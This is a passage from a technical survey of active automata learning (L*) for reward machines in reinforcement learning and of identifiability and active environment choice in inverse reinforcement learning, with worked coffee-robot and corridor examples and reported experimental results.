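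More informative answers can reduce the number of questions. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) consider a teacher who also indicates whether an unrewarded trace could still become rewarded if it continued. If it couldn't, the learner can fill in 0 for every longer trace that begins the same way. They prove that their version of L* always asks fewer questions when the rule has such traces. These traces occur in an office task where stepping on a decoration ends all chance of reward, but not under Rule A, where the robot can always fetch coffee and deliver it.

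### How queries avoid the hardness of fixed data

Gold proved that finding the smallest machine that fits a given log is NP-complete. With a fixed log, many entries in the observation table would be blank, and each way of filling them in could produce a different machine. L* doesn't contradict Gold's result, because it fills in those entries by querying the teacher.

L* never has to undo a decision. It keeps traces with different rows separate permanently, because the teacher's answers are correct. Traces with equal rows may later turn out to be different, but then L* only has to add a row or a column. EDSM, in contrast, made an early mistake with co that led to further wrong merges. L* also does not need to search for a smallest machine, because every state in its hypothesis has a different row and is therefore necessary.

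The cryptographic result of Kearns and Valiant doesn't apply either, because a learner with membership queries can do more than eavesdrop. It can choose an encrypted message and have the owner of the secret key reveal one bit of the original. Encryption that is secure against an eavesdropper isn't necessarily secure against someone who can do this.

### What each kind of query contributes

L* needs both membership and equivalence queries. For example, a rule might give reward only after one particular sequence of 20 coffees and office visits. Its acceptor has 22 states, one for each number of correct events so far (0 to 20) and one for traces that have gone wrong. A learner with only membership queries has to try the sequences one at a time, and each "no" rules out only the sequence it tried. In the worst case it needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 queries. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for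 Equivalence Queries*, notes that membership queries alone are not enough to learn in polynomial time, even if the learner knows a limit on the number of states.

An equivalence query solves the password problem at once, because when L* proposes "never rewarded", the only possible counterexample is the password itself. In her 1988 paper, Angluin shows that if the teacher answers equivalence queries with only yes or no, without a counterexample, the learner still needs at least 2²⁰ − 1 queries in the worst case.

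Angluin's 1990 paper settled the harder question of whether equivalence queries alone are enough. If a learner can guess only one password at a time, the teacher can answer every wrong guess with the guessed password itself as the counterexample, which eliminates only that guess. The learner can overcome this by proposing "never rewarded". On any given trace, most candidate rules agree with that hypothesis, so any counterexample to it eliminates most of them.

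For her proof, Angluin constructs families of automata in which any small automaton the learner proposes has a counterexample that nearly all the remaining candidates already classify correctly, so the counterexample eliminates very few of them. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only equivalence queries can identify every automaton in polynomial time. The result needs no assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it requires each hypothesis to be an automaton. A learner that could propose any set of traces could propose the majority vote of all the remaining candidates, and each counterexample would then eliminate at least half of them. Storing and computing such a vote is usually impractical.

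In the run on rule A, the equivalence query produced co, which showed that a reward was possible. But co is a counterexample to "never rewarded" under both rules, and only the membership query about coo distinguished them. The final equivalence query was also necessary, because the eleven answers also fit a rule that stops giving rewards after the tenth delivery.

### Random tests in place of the equivalence query

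Equivalence queries are much harder to answer than membership queries. A person may know whether a particular delivery deserves a reward but still be unable to check every case in a transition table. Hsiung and colleagues, whose algorithm replaces membership queries with preference queries, note that an exact check may be infeasible if the teacher and the learner share no way of representing the rule. Fernando and colleagues call equivalence queries almost always infeasible in practice.

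Rens and colleagues note that if the number of states has a known limit, a finite set of tests can determine whether the hypothesis is correct. The password example shows how large that set may have to be. The alternative in Angluin's 1988 paper is to test the hypothesis on random traces drawn from some probability distribution D. The learner obtains the true labels of these traces and compares them with its predictions. The first disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

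The number of tests depends on two choices. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest acceptable error, where the error is the probability that the hypothesis mislabels a trace drawn from D. The confidence parameter δ is the largest acceptable probability of ending up with a hypothesis whose error exceeds ε. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉

traces, where the brackets mean rounding up. A hypothesis with an error above ε passes one test with a probability below 1 − ε. It passes all qᵢ with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^qᵢ, which is at most e^(−εqᵢ) and therefore at most δ/2ⁱ. The chances of wrongly accepting the first, second, third and later hypotheses add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ. The term i ln 2 makes the tests stricter with each new hypothesis, so the total risk stays below δ however many there are.

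With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis must agree with 100 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 368.9 traces, which rounds up to 369. The second must agree with 439. If each event in a trace drawn from D were chosen by a coin toss, "never rewarded" would fail quickly for rule A, because a quarter of the traces with two or more events end in co. The correct acceptor would then pass its 439 tests. These tests far outnumber the eleven traces in the table, so most of the traces are now used to check the answer.

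Tests can also outnumber membership queries for larger machines. With the same ε and δ, a learner that goes through 64 hypotheses may need about 163,000 test traces, while a 64-state acceptor needs at most 12,544 membership queries. Greater accuracy also requires more tests, with 3,689 for the first hypothesis alone at ε = 0.001.

Passing the tests guarantees a low error only on traces from D. Suppose the true rule stops rewarding deliveries after the tenth. The shortest trace that distinguishes it from rule A contains eleven deliveries, or 22 events. If no trace from D is longer than 20 events, rule A's acceptor has zero error under D and will pass any number of tests. A robot that relies on it through a long working day will keep making deliveries after the tenth, even though they earn no reward.

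Even when D includes the revealing traces, they may be too rare for the test to catch. If D consists of random traces of 20 events, "never rewarded" is wrong about the password rule less than once in a million traces. It passes 369 tests with a probability of about 99.96%, and accepting it is correct by the standard the learner has set. But an agent that acts on it has no reason to look for the password and will probably never earn a reward.

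## When the environment has to answer the questions

An agent learning on its own has no teacher who knows the rule, so to use L* it must get the answers to both kinds of query from its own runs. The environment only gives a reward, or none, for what the agent actually does.

To answer a membership query, the agent has to carry out a task. For example, to find out whether the trace coo earns a reward, the robot has to fetch coffee, enter the office, leave, enter again without taking more coffee, and note the last reward. Velasquez and colleagues explain that this is hard because L* specifies a sequence of events, but the agent controls only its actions, so it has to find actions that produce those events in that order.

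For an equivalence query, the agent acts on its hypothesis and compares every reward with the prediction. The first mismatch serves as the counterexample, but runs without a mismatch never prove the hypothesis right. These runs come from the agent's own policy, so a robot that believes rule A (only visits with fresh coffee earn 1) may never visit without fresh coffee, and so never find out that rule B (every visit after the first coffee earns 1) is true.

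### What one answer costs

Actions often fail. Suppose that each step of a queried trace succeeds with probability 0.6 and that one failure spoils the attempt. A ten-step trace then comes out right with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the agent needs about 165 attempts on average. The cost grows exponentially with the length of the trace:

| Steps in the trace | Average number of attempts |
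|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 165 |
| 20 | 27,351 |

The number of steps these attempts take depends on whether the agent can restart immediately after a failure. If it can, an attempt at the ten-step trace lasts about 2.5 steps on average, and the agent needs about 411 steps to get the answer. If it has to play out a 60-step episode each time, it needs about 9,900.

How hard a query is to answer also depends on what the trace records. If it lists every square the robot crosses, any slip makes the trace wrong. If it lists only events such as c and o, the robot can slip on its way to the coffee machine and carry on, as long as it doesn't enter the office. To answer the query coo, the robot then has to get only three events right, however many squares lie between them.

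Some traces are impossible to produce, however many times a robot tries. For example, it can't jump from one corner of the floor to the opposite one. But L* will query such jumps if the letters of the trace are squares, because it tries every letter after every prefix.

### When the agent gives up

An agent therefore needs a limit on its attempts. In Gaon and Brafman's implementation, an agent that fails k times to produce a queried trace records the trace as not rewarded. With k = 100, it would fail to produce the earlier ten-step trace about 55% of the time, and would then enter 0 in the table even if the trace earns a reward.

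Suppose rule B is true and the query coo times out. The agent records 0, but the right answer is 1. The longer query cooo begins with the same three events, so it times out too. Without these two answers, L* builds the acceptor for rule A, and the agent has no reason to produce coo again.

A false 0 can also add states. Suppose rule A is true and the query cco times out. The row for cc then matches the row for the empty trace, so the hypothesis implies that taking a second coffee cancels the first. If the robot later happens to take two coffees and deliver one, it earns a reward and has a counterexample. But standard L* has no step for withdrawing an answer. If the 0 stays in the table, the next hypothesis contains the same mistake, and the same trace is a counterexample again.

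Recording 0 for an impossible trace can do harm, even though the agent will never miss a reward because of it. A sequence of moves may lead to a reward from one square and be impossible from another. The two rows then differ, so L* creates separate states that reflect only the layout of the floor.

Gaon and Brafman prove that their L* agent converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that a finite automaton can represent the reward. L* makes a bounded number of queries, and in the proof each attempt at a queried trace has some fixed positive chance of success, so the agent eventually produces the trace. It also eventually finds counterexamples, because it never stops trying every action in every state. Once the automaton is right, the reward is Markovian in the product of the environment and the automaton, and the underlying learning method converges as usual. The proof assumes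 that the agent never gives up on a query and never receives an impossible one, so it doesn't cover the agent in the experiments, which gives up after k attempts.

### L* and EDSM in the same agents

Gaon and Brafman compared L* with the state-merging algorithm EDSM by putting each into two kinds of agent. One used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. The other used R-max, which builds a model of the environment and assumes that any action it has rarely tried leads to the highest possible reward. The EDSM agents also collected their own traces, recording what happened while they pursued reward. So the experiments compare queries with fresh data that wasn't collected to answer specific questions. They don't show how either would compare with a fixed log.

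The simpler tests were bandit tasks, in which the agent picks one of several arms at each step and the environment has only one state. Four versions gave a reward for:

- playing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3;
- the same sequence, with the reward arriving three steps later;
- playing arm 3 twice and then arm 2;
- either the first or the third of these sequences.

Episodes lasted 20 steps and training lasted 4 million. L* did much better than EDSM. The trace in this task consists only of the agent's own choices, so the agent can produce any queried trace on its first attempt if the trace fits into an episode. The agent's exploration also exposed wrong hypotheses fairly quickly. EDSM often produced automata that had too many states or missed the rule, and the agent earned less while it used them. Q-learning and R-max without an automaton earned nothing, because their best policy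 was to play one arm forever.

The robot world was a 5 by 5 grid with two stains to clean and two fruits to put in a basket. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.6 and to each side with probability 0.2. Cleaning, picking and putting failed 40% of the time. Each move carried a penalty of 1. An episode lasted at most 60 steps. Training lasted 25 million steps, with 11 runs for each combination.

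| Reward scheme | With R-max | With Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Picking a fruit after all stains are clean | EDSM approached the best policy after about 8 million steps; L* made no significant progress | EDSM beat even the agent that had the correct automaton |
| 2. As in 1, but only for the first fruit, paid three steps later | EDSM gradually approached the best policy; L* did not converge | EDSM reached the best policy after about 3 million steps; L* did poorly |
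| 3. Picking a fruit straight after two moves to the right | L* reached the best policy by about 10 million steps; EDSM got stuck | Same result |
| 4. Schemes 1 and 3 together | Both reached a policy with two rewards, short of the best | L* collected half the rewards after about 15 million steps; EDSM collected one |

Gaon and Brafman conclude that L* suits short, simple rules and that EDSM works better in the more realistic robot world. They argue that L* failed on scheme 1 because the agent could seldom produce the traces L* needed. This made the agent a poor teacher, and L* slowly built a large automaton that fitted one particular map. False zeros from timed-out queries would produce this kind of automaton.

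Noise alone can't explain the results, since it was the same in all four schemes. Scheme 3 depends only on the last three actions, whereas scheme 1 depends on everything the robot has cleaned since the episode began. To explain EDSM's trouble with scheme 3, Gaon and Brafman observe that an agent that has found one reward tends to repeat the path that led to it, which gives the automaton learner little new data. L*'s queries interrupt this repetition, but the EDSM agent has nothing comparable. Gaon and Brafman suggest steering exploration towards traces that would help EDSM choose between merges, which would make EDSM an active learner too.

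There are two reasons not to read the table as a ranking of the two algorithms. First, the experimenters helped EDSM by keeping at most 1,000 unrewarded traces, gradually shortening the traces, and rerunning the algorithm on shorter ones whenever the automaton exceeded 20 states. Second, the policy's reward is an imperfect measure of the automaton. With Q-learning on scheme 1, EDSM's automata earned more reward than the correct one because they partly encoded where the objects lay on that map, information that helps there but is not part of the rule.

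### Rewarding the agent for answering

Gaon and Brafman's agent attempts the next action of the queried trace, which may fail. AFRAI-RL, Xu and colleagues' L*-based method, treats answering as a separate reinforcement learning problem. For each queried trace, it constructs a small reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the next event in the trace occurs. For the trace coo, the robot receives 1 for taking coffee, 1 for entering the office and 1 for entering it again.

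The agent keeps two value functions, which are tables estimating the future reward from each action in each state. One learns from the invented rewards and guides the agent when it answers membership queries, while the other learns from real rewards and guides it when it acts on the hypothesis. With a single table, practice at producing odd traces would distort the agent's estimates of what earns real reward. The invented reward is only a rough guide because it doesn't penalise extra events. For example, a run of c, c, o, o earns all three points without answering the query coo.

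The queried traces in AFRAI-RL include guesses about the rewards, so the robot can sometimes stop early. Suppose the query is whether c, o, o earns 0, 1, 1. If the robot delivers its coffee and receives 0 instead of 1, the answer is already "no", and the robot doesn't need to make the last visit.

AFRAI-RL gives up on a query after 500 episodes and records a "no", but it keeps a list of the queries that timed out and checks each later run against it. If a run begins with one of the listed traces and shows the same rewards, AFRAI-RL changes the answer to "yes" and rebuilds the hypothesis. In the example where coo timed out under rule B, a single double visit would be enough to correct the table. But that visit would have to happen by accident, because the agent doesn't deliberately retry old queries.

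Xu and colleagues tested AFRAI-RL on three tasks in OfficeWorld and two in a 21 by 21 grid modelled on Minecraft. In both, the agent slipped to each side with probability 0.05. They compared it with three methods that make no queries:

- **JIRP-SAT** is the SAT-based method of Xu, Gavran and colleagues, which infers a new machine after each wrong prediction.
- **LRM-QRM** is the method of Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues.
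- **PPO2** is a standard reinforcement learning method that received a history of past states in place of a machine.

The table shows the average over ten runs:

| Task | AFRAI-RL reached the best policy after | Training ended after |
|---|---|---|
| Office 1: visit a, b, a, c | 0.2 million steps | 1 million |
| Office 2: visit b, c, a, then repeat | 1.8 million | 2 million |
| Office 3: visit c, b, a, b, c, a | 4.0 million | 6 million |
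| Make a hammer (five events) | 0.19 million | 0.4 million |
| Make a spear (five events) | 0.17 million | 0.25 million |

Only one competitor reached the best policy on any task: JIRP-SAT, on office task 3, after about 4.5 million steps.

The paper's introduction puts the advantage at 88.8% "at worst". On office task 3, the only task that allows a direct comparison, AFRAI-RL needed 4.0 million steps and JIRP-SAT needed 4.5 million. AFRAI-RL therefore used about 11% fewer steps, which made it 12.5% faster. The 88.8% figure appears to be the ratio of the two step counts (88.9% from these rounded numbers), which the paper reports as if it were the improvement.

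On the other four tasks, how much the other methods' failures mean depends on the training limit. On office task 1, AFRAI-RL clearly won, because the other methods had five times as many steps as it needed and still didn't reach the best policy. They had about twice as many on the hammer task and about one and a half times as many on the spear task. On office task 2, training stopped soon after AFRAI-RL succeeded. If JIRP-SAT had been proportionally as slow there as on office task 3, it would have needed 2.025 million steps, just over the limit of 2 million.

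### How long an episode has to be

Xu and colleagues also prove that AFRAI-RL converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. Unlike Gaon and Brafman's theorem, this one allows for timed-out queries, because later runs can correct the answers. But it requires episodes of at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of states in the environment and |A| is the number of states in the true reward machine. With OfficeWorld's 108 squares and a machine of six states for office task 3, the formula gives about 4.5 × 10³³ steps. For the Minecraft grid, with 441 squares, it gives more than 10¹³³. The experiments used episodes of 200, 400 and 800 steps, so the theorem says nothing about them. Long episodes are a sufficient condition for convergence, and the experiments suggest that they are far from necessary.

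The requirement was also needlessly strict. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) traces a bound of this kind to the proof for JIRP, which converts the environment into a deterministic automaton that can have exponentially many states, and gives a shorter argument. It considers the shortest trace that can occur in the environment and exposes a wrong hypothesis. Each step of that trace has a triple of states, one each for the environment, the true machine and the hypothesis. No triple can occur twice, because cutting out everything between the two occurrences would leave a shorter trace that can still occur and still exposes the error. The trace is therefore no longer than the number of triples.

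For office task 3, with six states in each machine, that is at most 108 × 6 × 6 = 3,888 steps. This is still almost five times the episode length in the experiment, but a simulator could easily run episodes that long. The argument covers only the search for counterexamples. L* may need longer episodes for some membership queries, because it adds suffixes to the counterexamples it receives.

### If the agent knows the dynamics

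An agent that knows how its actions affect the environment can plan its answers. Rens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the dynamics and has to learn only the reward. For each queried trace, they construct an MDP whose states record both where the agent is and how much of the trace it has produced so far. A program called STORM then computes the best strategy in polynomial time. The agent can maximise either of two things:

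- **The chance of success per attempt.** If this chance is α, the agent has the answer after n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.
- **Speed.** The strategy minimises the expected number of steps to an answer, including restarts. The experiments used this version.

Both versions require an agent that can reset the environment at any time. They find the best strategy for producing a trace, but if even that strategy has a small α, the query still takes a lot of interaction with the environment.

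Rens and colleagues also address the case where the agent has found nothing that contradicts its hypothesis. A human expert names an average reward per step that the agent should be able to achieve. If the best policy under the hypothesis would earn less than that average, the hypothesis must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it follows the hypothesis.

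Suppose that rule B is true, the robot's hypothesis is rule A, and fetching and delivering a coffee takes 20 steps. The robot expects to earn at most 1/20 = 0.05 per step, but it could earn 0.5 by stepping out of the office and back in. If the expert's figure is 0.1, the robot infers that its hypothesis is missing something and starts to search. If the figure is 0.04, the robot keeps rule A and earns 0.05 indefinitely. The theorems guarantee only that the agent either obtains the reward its hypothesis predicts or finds a counterexample, and that it eventually has a hypothesis worth at least the expert's figure, provided that this figure is achievable.

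In three small simulated worlds, the agent averaged 835 membership queries in a treasure hunt, 6,060 in a mail and doughnut delivery task, and 850 in a grid puzzle. It also met 509, 152 and 248 counterexamples while acting on its hypotheses. L* would need only a few counterexamples from an ideal teacher to learn machines this small, so these totals probably include many repeats. The agent learned the correct machines and clearly outperformed a neural network trained by Q-learning. But the network had no access to the dynamics, and its input counted past events of each kind without recording their order. The result shows that planned queries work, but not how much they improve on a good passive method.

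### If the rewards are random

When rewards are random, one run is no longer enough to answer a membership query. Velasquez and colleagues (cited in later papers under Taylor Dohmen's name) consider a coffee machine that makes weak coffee 10% of the time. The office rejects weak coffee, so the same trace, co, usually earns 1 but sometimes 0. Each table entry in their version of L* records how often each reward occurred. The algorithm uses AFRAI-RL's method of invented rewards to produce the same trace many times.

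Two entries count as different only if the frequencies of some reward differ by more than

√(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′),

where N and N′ are the numbers of runs behind the two entries, and α = 1/M³ for a total of M samples in the table. Telling a delivery that pays 90% of the time from a visit that never pays takes about 36 runs of each, if M is 100. Telling the faulty coffee machine from a perfect one, which pays 100% of the time, takes about 5,800 runs of each, with M at 12,000. Each run still has to produce the right trace. If that takes 165 attempts, even the easy comparison needs almost 6,000 attempts per trace.

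The frequency table handles timeouts better than a table of zeros and ones. An entry with no runs stays empty, and the algorithm treats an empty entry as compatible with any other. A missing answer can therefore lead the learner to treat two different states as one, but it doesn't introduce a false 0.

Errors in detecting events cause a different problem. If the detector misses a coffee, the agent records the reward under the wrong trace. More runs won't help if the detector keeps making the same mistake. Parac and colleagues address this by giving uncertain examples less weight, but their method learns from the traces the agent happens to produce and makes no membership queries.

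### Work from 2025 and 2026

All these experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used small simulated worlds. More recent papers have developed the methods further but haven't settled the comparison. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues cite AFRAI-RL as faster than JIRP, but they build their own method on JIRP's approach of acting until something contradicts the hypothesis. They test it against Q-learning agents with and without knowledge of the hidden rule, but not against L*. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) also follows JIRP and makes no membership queries.

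In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) work with fixed traces. They argue that passive learning matters more in practice because many applications allow only limited interaction. Their state-merging method is up to a thousand times faster than earlier passive methods. This speedup reduces computing time, but the burden of a query is mostly the actions needed to answer it.

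One of their examples shows another obstacle to answering queries. An agent earns a reward for sitting on a sofa after visiting a toilet, but the toilet is in a locked room and the key is somewhere else. The agent sees only which room it is in. A reward machine with two states, for before and after the toilet, predicts every reward correctly. But an agent that remembers only whether it has visited the toilet doesn't know whether it has the key, so it can't reliably carry out the query "toilet, then sofa". Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second automaton that keeps track of how past events affect what the agent can do next.

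Murjani and Patel's *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) has the most useful recent result on which question to ask when an agent must limit its queries. For two candidate models and a fixed policy, they determine whether data from that policy could ever tell the models apart. If it can't, the odds between the models never change, however much data the agent collects. This can happen even if the agent visits every state. In one example, an agent sees a cue and can then either wait or run to the end of a corridor. The models disagree only about whether the end of the corridor reveals the cue. An agent that always waits passes through all the memory states of the correct model but learns nothing about which model is correct.

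Their algorithm runs both models side by side and searches for a reachable pair of states in which some action has different consequences. For the coffee rules, the search reaches such a pair after the first delivery, when rule A's machine is back in u₀ and rule B's is still in u₁. It then returns coo as the missing experiment. A policy that always fetches coffee at this point never runs that experiment. The fast version of the test assumes that the actions a policy might take don't depend on the past. The coffee robot's policy breaks this assumption, but Murjani and Patel describe a way to convert such cases.

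The algorithm agreed with an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models tested, and it took under five seconds on a product with about a million pairs of states. In three of the four test environments, the original policy could never have distinguished the candidates, and adding the experiment the algorithm identified made it possible to distinguish them each time.

With rules A and B as the candidates, this approach needs one query where L* used eleven traces, which saves many attempts if each query or trace takes 165. But someone has to supply the candidates. If the true rule stops rewarding deliveries after the tenth, the answer to coo still favours rule A over rule B, and the agent settles on the wrong rule. L* can in principle recover from this because its hypotheses are not limited to a list, but only after the agent makes an eleventh delivery in a single run and notices that it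 earned no reward.

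## Demonstrations without visible rewards, and choosing where they are given

In the methods so far, the learner finds out what rewards at least some traces earn. Often nobody can provide these rewards. A good driver can demonstrate good driving but would struggle to score each manoeuvre. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses only such demonstrations. The learner sees which states an expert visits and which actions the expert takes there, and looks for a reward that would make this behaviour optimal.

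An agent could instead copy the expert's actions, a method known as behaviour cloning. This works as long as the environment stays the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that predicting what the expert would do in a changed environment requires knowing the specific reward the expert pursues, not just a reward that reproduces the old behaviour.

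How much the behaviour reveals about the reward depends on the expert. If the expert always takes a best action, even a reward of 0 everywhere explains what it does, because every action is then equally good. Most of the theory assumes an expert that sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are. In state s, it chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(ηQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then continuing to choose actions by the same rule, and η sets how reliably the expert prefers better actions. The frequency of each action then shows how its value compares with the others.

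### What one environment leaves open

Suppose an expert starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at each end. It can go to the left goal and earn 0.6, go to the right goal and earn 0.8, or stay put and earn 0. Then the run ends. The learner knows that staying earns 0 and that η = 5, but doesn't know what the goals are worth.

If a wall blocks the way to the right goal, the expert goes left about 20 times as often as it stays, since e^(5 × 0.6) ≈ 20. With enough runs, the learner can estimate the left goal's reward to any accuracy. But it can't learn the right goal's reward, because changing that reward from −1 to 1 wouldn't change the probability of any run.

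Without the wall, the expert goes right in 72% of runs, left in 27% and stays in 1%. If the expert always took the best action, a single run to the right would show that the right goal is worth at least as much as the left one. Because this expert is noisier, one run is only evidence of this, but the frequencies over many runs reveal both rewards.

The blocked goal is an unreachable state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that, in general, rewards on impossible transitions can change arbitrarily without affecting anything. A second ambiguity would arise if the learner didn't know what staying earns, because it could then add the same number to all three rewards and predict the same behaviour. The same holds for longer tasks if the agent can't affect how long a run lasts.

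The third ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward R₁ to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run that starts in s₀, the extra terms add up to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …, which cancels to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this amount, so it has no reason to act differently. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Ng and colleagues (1999) with proving that the optimal policies stay the same under any dynamics.

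Shaping is harmless under any dynamics, but it can cause errors when the learner stores a reward for each state and action, without the next state. Suppose a worker in a hall can take a blue door to a coffee room or a red door to a storeroom, and earns 1 for drinking coffee. If the coffee room is given a potential of 1 and everything else 0, entering the coffee room earns γ and drinking the coffee earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the reward has moved one step earlier. A learner that stores it as a reward for entering the coffee room will still predict correctly if somebody swaps the two rooms. A learner that stores it as a reward for taking the blue door explains the original behaviour equally well, but after the swap it will expect the worker to walk into the storeroom.

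Cao and colleagues describe every reward of this kind that fits a given policy π in a given environment. Each has the form

f(s, a) = (1/η) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and v can be any function of the state. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over where the action may lead. The dynamics p appear in the formula, so a reward from this family may no longer fit the expert's behaviour once the dynamics change.

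Counting gives the same result. OfficeWorld has 108 squares and four directions, so a reward for each square and direction consists of 432 numbers. The expert's four probabilities on a square must add up to 1, so its policy contains only 3 × 108 = 324 independent numbers. That leaves 108 of the reward's degrees of freedom undetermined, one value of v for each square.

### Why more data from the same place cannot help

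The argument has three steps:

1. The reward affects the data only through the expert's policy. Given the policy and the dynamics, the probability of every possible run is fixed.
2. In one environment, all the rewards in the family above produce the same policy.
3. So they all give every possible data set the same probability, and no data set can favour one of them over another.

A million more demonstrations would give a more accurate estimate of the policy and the dynamics, but would not narrow the choice of v. If a learner initially gives more weight to some of these rewards, for instance because they are simpler, the demonstrations will not change the relative weights within the family.

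The first step assumes that the learner sees only behaviour, so the expert could still help by saying what it wants. The second assumes that the expert's policy never changes. Cao and colleagues prove that an expert working to a known deadline can reveal the whole reward in a single environment, up to a constant. The expert's last choice depends only on the immediate reward, while its earlier choices also depend on what comes later, so comparing them separates the immediate reward from the value of what follows. The result requires that the expert could be in any state at the deadline, and that its possible routes divide their time among the states in sufficiently different ways. Restricting the form of the reward, for example by assuming that it doesn't depend on the action, also removes the ambiguity under suitable conditions.

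Cao and colleagues show that an expert's behaviour also usually determines the reward up to a constant if the expert acts in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, or with two different discount factors. In OfficeWorld, this would mean solving 432 equations for 216 unknowns, the values of v in the two environments. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. If no reward fits both policies, the learner has misunderstood something about the expert.

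### Letting the learner set the task

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a problem of choosing demonstrations. In their setup, a human has a fixed but unknown reward θ(s) between −1 and 1 for each state, which covers general concerns such as courtesy to other drivers. Each task adds a known reward R(s), for example for parking the car, and the human acts optimally for the sum of the two.

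If the agent can set the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It builds a world in which the human can stay in a state s forever or move to a reference state worth 0. If the human stays when R(s) = 0, then θ(s) is at least 0. The agent next sets R(s) = −0.5, and if the human leaves, θ(s) is at most 0.5. Each demonstration halves the remaining range in every state at once, so seven are enough to find θ to within 0.01, however many states there are.

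If the agent can't choose the tasks, it proposes a policy for each one, and the human gives a demonstration only when the proposal is worse than optimal by more than some tolerance. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes a limited number of such mistakes, at most about 6,300 for 21 states and a tolerance of 0.01. This tolerance applies to the loss from a bad policy, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the seven demonstrations. They also prove that, for any algorithm, the worst-case number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to the number of states.

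The worst case requires tasks that keep exposing what the agent doesn't know. If the same task comes up every day, the agent never identifies θ, but it can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes until the task changes.

The seven-demonstration result assumes a human who never errs and an agent that can create any task. Amin and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which the agent can set R but must use a fixed environment. Its accuracy in identifying θ then depends on how much the available policies differ in the states they visit, and it learns nothing if they all visit the same states equally often.

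### Information as curvature

A robotics laboratory can change an object's friction or weight fairly easily, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has a list of environments that share a reward but have different dynamics. In each of n rounds, it picks one environment and receives m demonstrations there. Most earlier active methods kept the dynamics fixed and chose which states or trajectories to ask about. Some of these, such as the method of Bajgar and colleagues, are Bayesian.

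The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the noisy choice rule above with a known η. The learner looks for the weights that best fit the demonstrations. A few demonstrations will determine a weight if changing it slightly makes the fit much worse, but no number of them will if changing it doesn't affect the fit. Villin and colleagues measure information by the curvature of the fitting error, which shows how sensitive the fit is to changes in the weights.

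In the corridor, the curvature for a goal's reward is ηp(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert goes to that goal. For the right goal, the curvature is 5 × 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 1 when the corridor is open and 0 when the wall is up. For the left goal behind the wall, where p is about 0.95, it is 0.23, because an expert that almost always makes the same choice shows little about how strongly it prefers that choice.

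With many unknown weights, the curvature for a given environment is a matrix. The directions in which it is zero are combinations of weights that demonstrations in that environment cannot determine, and they arise from potential shaping and unreachable states. Information from different environments adds up, so demonstrations in one environment can determine combinations that those in another leave undetermined.

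The learner picks the environment that offers the most information relative to what it already has. If one environment offers 5 units along a direction where the learner already has 10, and another offers 1 unit along a direction where it has 0.1, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 10, so the learner picks the second.

The curvature also depends on the reward the learner is trying to find, because p does. The method therefore starts with a round-robin warm-up, taking the environments in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough to estimate the curvatures, it starts choosing environments.

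Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The loss is how much less a policy trained on the learned reward earns than the expert's policy. Errors in the weights typically shrink only as 1/√n, but close to the optimum the loss depends on the square of the error. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. Their guarantee for round-robin worsens in proportion to that number.

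In an environment outside the list, part of the loss may never go away. If every available corridor has the wall, no choice among them will reveal what the right goal is worth, so an agent sent into an open corridor has to guess. Only adding a new environment to the list can help. A mistaken expert also adds a permanent error, proportional to how far its behaviour falls short of the best. The learner can be mistaken too. If it assumes the wrong η, its reward estimates will be off by a constant factor, because the expert's behaviour depends only on η times the reward.

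### What choosing the environment gained

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each list had ten environments, and the learner received 100 demonstrations, one per round. When all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, choosing among them did not help, and copying the expert worked about as well as learning a reward.

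Two other kinds of list were more varied. In "uniform" lists, rewards learned in one environment transferred about equally well to any other. In "arbitrary" lists, some environments resembled each other and others were isolated. After training, the researchers measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that were not on the list:

| Method | Uniform list | Arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
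| Warm-up for a third of the rounds, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
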